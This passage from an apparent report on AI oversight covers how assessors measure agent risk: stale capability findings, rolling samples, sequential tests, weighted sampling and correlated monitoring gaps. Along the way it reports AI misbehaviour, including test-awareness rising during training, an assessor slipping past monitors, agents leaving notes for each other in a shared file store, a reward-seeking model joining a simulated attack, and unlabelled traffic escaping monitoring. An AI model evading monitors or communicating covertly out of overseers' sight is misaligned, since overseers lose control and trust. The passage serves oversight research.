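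These figures are uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval from 5 to 66 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) argues that the charts also misrepresent real work. Inside OpenAI, the length of research task that agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Both growth rates could be right, because METR's tasks are easier to score than most real work. An overseer worried about hacking, where success is easy to check, should probably plan for METR's faster rate.

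Rankings change quickly too. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into one index, which GPT-4 led for about a year from March 2023. Since a rival overtook it, the lead has changed hands 17 times, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. But a new leader isn't always much better than the old one. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 2 points in seven weeks, which is less than the width of the 90% interval for o1's score (nearly 3 points).

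Publication takes time as well. METR's Frontier Risk Report covered the four weeks to 16 March 2026 and came out 64 days later. If time horizons double every four months, they would have grown by over 40% in between. METR published its study of Anthropic's acceleration only a week after finishing it on 29 October, but at least one of the three unreleased models it covered finished training during the study. Infobae reports that METR's understanding of what might slow Anthropic down changed several times during the work.

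Published estimates of Anthropic's speed-up rose from "at least 1.5" to METR's 1.9 in about six weeks, as thezvi notes. The rise may reflect further acceleration, or the true speed-up may not have changed, since METR's 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

### What goes out of date first

A finding that a model *can't* do something quickly becomes outdated. miclchen's *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk* calls safety cases built on such findings "inability arguments", which it says get harder to sustain as models improve. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 relied mainly on the model's time horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes. Three months later, even the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon was nearly twice that. METR's conclusion about the older model may still be correct, but an overseer could not apply it to the newer one. A finding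 that a model *can* do something stays relevant longer, because developers rarely release successors that are worse at it.

A model's behaviour can change within a single training run. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the rate at which the model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20% during training.

A monitor's accuracy can change whenever the developer changes the monitor or the agents it watches. METR's assessor got past Anthropic's monitors with modest effort, but METR said the monitors would have caught the assessor almost immediately if they had also read the assessor's notes and brainstorming. This is reassuring only while agents need to write down their plans.

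Governance and incentives usually change more slowly. A finding about who can block a release may hold for a year, but a board could make it outdated in one meeting. Brundage and colleagues recommend matching the frequency of checks to the pace of change.

| Subject of the finding | How it changes | Recommended check |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, safety culture, security practices | Slowly | In-depth review once or twice a year |
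| Training runs, releases, incidents | From one event to the next | Review after the event |
| Model behaviour, settings, users' habits | All the time | Automated monitoring |

They also want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse or drop to a lower grade when one of them changes. Similarly, an aviation organisation must apply to amend its certificate if changes mean it no longer meets the requirements. For the hypothetical developer, a certificate might record that the monitor caught 80% of planted breaches by agents without internet access. It would lapse the day the agents got internet access. Less clear-cut changes are harder to handle, because nobody has agreed how much more capable a model must become before it needs a new assessment.

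### Triggers, rolling samples and panels

Charnock and colleagues suggest starting a new review when agents get new tools or permissions, when monitoring changes or when a safeguard fails, as well as after serious incidents and big gains in capability. Such *event triggers* focus assessors' limited time on the moments when old findings are most likely to be wrong. But some triggers, such as serious incidents, occur only after harm has been done.

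Reviews that follow a bad month can also make a remedy look better than it is. Suppose the hypothetical developer confirms 80 harmful sessions in an average month and calls in assessors whenever there are 90 or more. Chance alone will push the count that high in about one month in seven. The expected count for the following month will still be 80, even if the assessors did nothing.

Regular checks cover the periods between triggers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two earlier exercises, for February to March and August to October 2026. The Hugging Face attack happened in July, between the two.

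In a *rolling sample*, the assessor draws a few cases continually instead of many once a year. An assessor who reads 250 random sessions a week has a 92% chance of finding at least one breach in the first week after the breach rate jumps to 1%. Combining 12 weeks with no breaches found gives 3,000 sessions and a much tighter upper bound of 0.1%, but only on the average rate over those weeks. If the rate was zero for 11 weeks and 1% in the last, the average is only about 0.08%. The bound would then be correct for the quarter even though the current rate is ten times higher, so it makes sense to report the latest week separately.

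A *panel* measures the same people, companies or tasks repeatedly, as GAO does with weapon programmes that appear in successive reports. It can mislead when members leave. METR (2026) had this problem when it repeated a study of whether AI speeds up programmers, with 10 people from the original study and 47 new ones. For the new recruits, it estimated a difference of only 4%, with an interval that included no effect. But METR thinks the true speed-up could be much higher among the programmers and tasks missing from the experiment, and it is redesigning the study.

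For model tests, a mix of old and new tasks works better than either alone. The old tasks show change since the last round, and the new ones help show whether the developer has trained its model on the old ones. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to keep test questions or train on them without the auditor's consent.

### Repeated checks and false alarms

Frequent checking creates a statistical problem. Suppose an assessor tests every month whether the breach rate has risen, using new data each time and accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is

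$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 46\%$$

If the assessor instead adds each month's data to the earlier data and retests the whole set, the results overlap and the chance of a false alarm rises more slowly. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 that it still reaches about 19% after ten equally spaced checks. It approaches 100% if the checks continue indefinitely.

*Sequential methods* keep the total risk of a false alarm across repeated checks at a chosen level, such as 5%. The simplest method divides that risk among the planned checks, so each of 12 monthly tests gets about 0.4%. This makes each test less likely to detect a real change.

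In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a more efficient approach that uses a running score. Suppose the hypothetical developer claims that its monitor catches 80% of planted breaches, and the assessor wants to know whether the figure has fallen to 60%. The score starts at 1. A miss is twice as likely at a 60% catch rate as at 80%, so each miss doubles the score. Each catch multiplies it by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. If the monitor still catches 80%, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often the assessor looks. If it catches only 60%, the score reaches 20 after roughly 30 planted breaches on average.

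After a monitor has performed well for a long time, the score is close to zero, so a sudden decline in performance could go unnoticed for months. Quality-control engineers solve this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. With resets, false alarms will happen sooner or later, and the overseer has to choose how many to tolerate.

### Using one method's results in another

Suppose that in one month the hypothetical developer's monitor flags 30 sessions in which agents left notes for other agents in a shared file store, and reviewers confirm all 30. An assessor then reads 3,000 random sessions from the other million or so and finds two more cases, which suggests that the monitor missed about 670. The monitor found most of the examples, but the random review was needed to estimate how common the behaviour was.

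A case study of several of these sessions shows that the agents had been given impossible tasks and were looking for help. The developer removes those tasks and stops agents from writing to the store. An auditor checks a random set of machines and tries to leave a note on each. Meanwhile, a regulator asks the other developers whether their agents also share a store. Finally, the assessor repeats the random review, because agents that have moved to another channel might not trigger the monitor.

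Researchers have similarly turned the Hugging Face attack into a test. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's standard automated tests found no severe misalignment in a reward-seeking model called Hacker-Opus, yet the model was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the attack. Tests based on past incidents are less likely to catch new kinds of misbehaviour, so random review is still necessary.

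### Weighting a risk-based sample

Assessors find more harm when they search where they expect it, but they then have to correct for that selection. Suppose the hypothetical developer classifies 10,000 of a month's 1,000,000 sessions as high-risk, and an assessor reads random samples from both the high-risk sessions and the rest.

| Group | Sessions | Read | Harmful | Each session read represents | Estimated total |
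|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 10,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Low-risk | 990,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 495 | 0 |

Five cases in 3,000 readings would suggest 1,667 in a million, but that ignores how heavily the assessor sampled the high-risk group. *Inverse-probability weighting* corrects for this by dividing each case by the probability that its session would be selected:

$$\hat T = \sum_i \frac{y_i}{p_i}$$

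Here *y* is 1 for a harmful session and 0 for a harmless one, and *p* is the session's chance of being selected. The five cases each had a one-in-ten chance, so each counts as ten and the estimate is 50.

That estimate is much less certain than it looks. The usual margin-of-error formula gives an interval of about 9 to 91, which is too narrow because the formula assumes that a group with no observed cases adds no uncertainty. By the rule of three, up to 0.15% of sessions in the low-risk group could be harmful, or about 1,500. Finding one harmful session among the 2,000 would have raised the estimate from 50 to 545.

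Reading high-risk sessions turns up more cases for engineers to study, but it is not the best way to estimate the total number of harmful sessions. If one low-risk session in 100,000 is harmful, an assessor would get the most precise estimate by taking about 80% of the readings from the low-risk group, because that group is 99 times as large as the high-risk group.

Risk-based inspections should always include a random sample of the cases that look safe. If the assessor skips the low-risk group entirely, statistical weighting cannot correct for the missing sessions. The random sample also tests the risk classification. A developer that updates its classification using only the cases it finds among high-risk sessions will keep checking the same kinds of sessions, even if agents have started to misbehave in others.

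### When agreement adds little

Several methods can agree because they are right or because they share a source of error. Suppose 30% of the hypothetical developer's harmful sessions leave no log. An automated monitor, an auditor and an embedded assessor each work from the logs and detect 80% of the harmful sessions recorded there. Each method on its own misses a harmful session 44% of the time. If their misses were unrelated, all three would miss the same session about 9% of the time. Because they use the same logs, the true figure is

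$$0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.2^3 \approx 31\%$$

More log reviews could not bring the share of harmful sessions missed below 30%. Reports from outside victims would cut it to about 15% even if they revealed only half of all harmful sessions, logged or not.

METR's trial at Anthropic found a gap that could have this effect. Charnock and colleagues explain that monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and that changing one setting could remove the label. Sessions without the label would have been missing from the monitor's flags and from any audit sample drawn from monitored traffic.

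Evidence about Anthropic's pace of development also comes largely from Anthropic. METR notes that the automation section of the company's February risk report relied on the company's own research tests, its monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how its staff used the model. METR's later study used Anthropic's benchmark scores and interviews with Anthropic researchers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement printed by ETV Bharat that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement showed that METR had interpreted the data much as the company did, but it was weaker evidence that the data were complete.

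Comparing sources from one company can still reveal errors in them. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. The benchmark scores showed only about a twofold speed-up in model progress. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

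Overseers can look for evidence the developer doesn't control, such as reports from other companies or whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues suggest paying whistleblowers bounties. They also recommend that auditors assume missing evidence is unfavourable when a developer refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditing standards allow. Different outside evaluations can miss the same problems. METR led or took part in much of the published work inside developers in 2026, so a mistake in its approach could affect several findings that seem independent.

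### Who can do the work

Continuous assessment, which Charnock and colleagues prefer, leaves no gaps between visits, avoids repeated set-up and lets assessors check that a fix still works after the system changes.

The burden on developers is probably manageable. Staff have to vet assessors and provide secure devices, and live tests can set off false alarms or disrupt other work. Unannounced visits might force a developer to pause a large training run. But incidents also disrupt work and cost money. OpenAI has said that the Hugging Face attack temporarily slowed its model development and caused expensive research delays.

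Evaluators have less room to expand. METR lists seven risk assessments and model evaluations published between March and September 2026. In November 2025, it was still seeking funding for all its main lines of work (METR, 2025). Every person it places inside a developer has less time for pre-release tests or research. Hiring is difficult partly because many experts own shares in the companies they would assess, and Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares. Auditors in other industries often consider their independence threatened when one client pays more than 10 to 15% of their fees. With so few frontier developers, AI auditors would find it hard to stay under that limit.

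If all nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index hosted six assessors, as Anthropic does, the work would take 54 full-time people. Sending two people to each company for three weeks every quarter would take about five full-time people, not counting the time to write reports. However, each company would have no assessors on site for 40 weeks of the year.

Software can do much of the checking between visits without resident staff. It can plant test breaches every day, draw random sessions for assessors to read and alert them when a developer changes a model or its permissions, provided the assessors control the software and can confirm that it captures everything. The few people available for permanent placements could then go to the developers with the most extensive internal deployment. Regulators should not base placements on which company has the top-ranked model, because they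 might then have to move the assessors every seven weeks.
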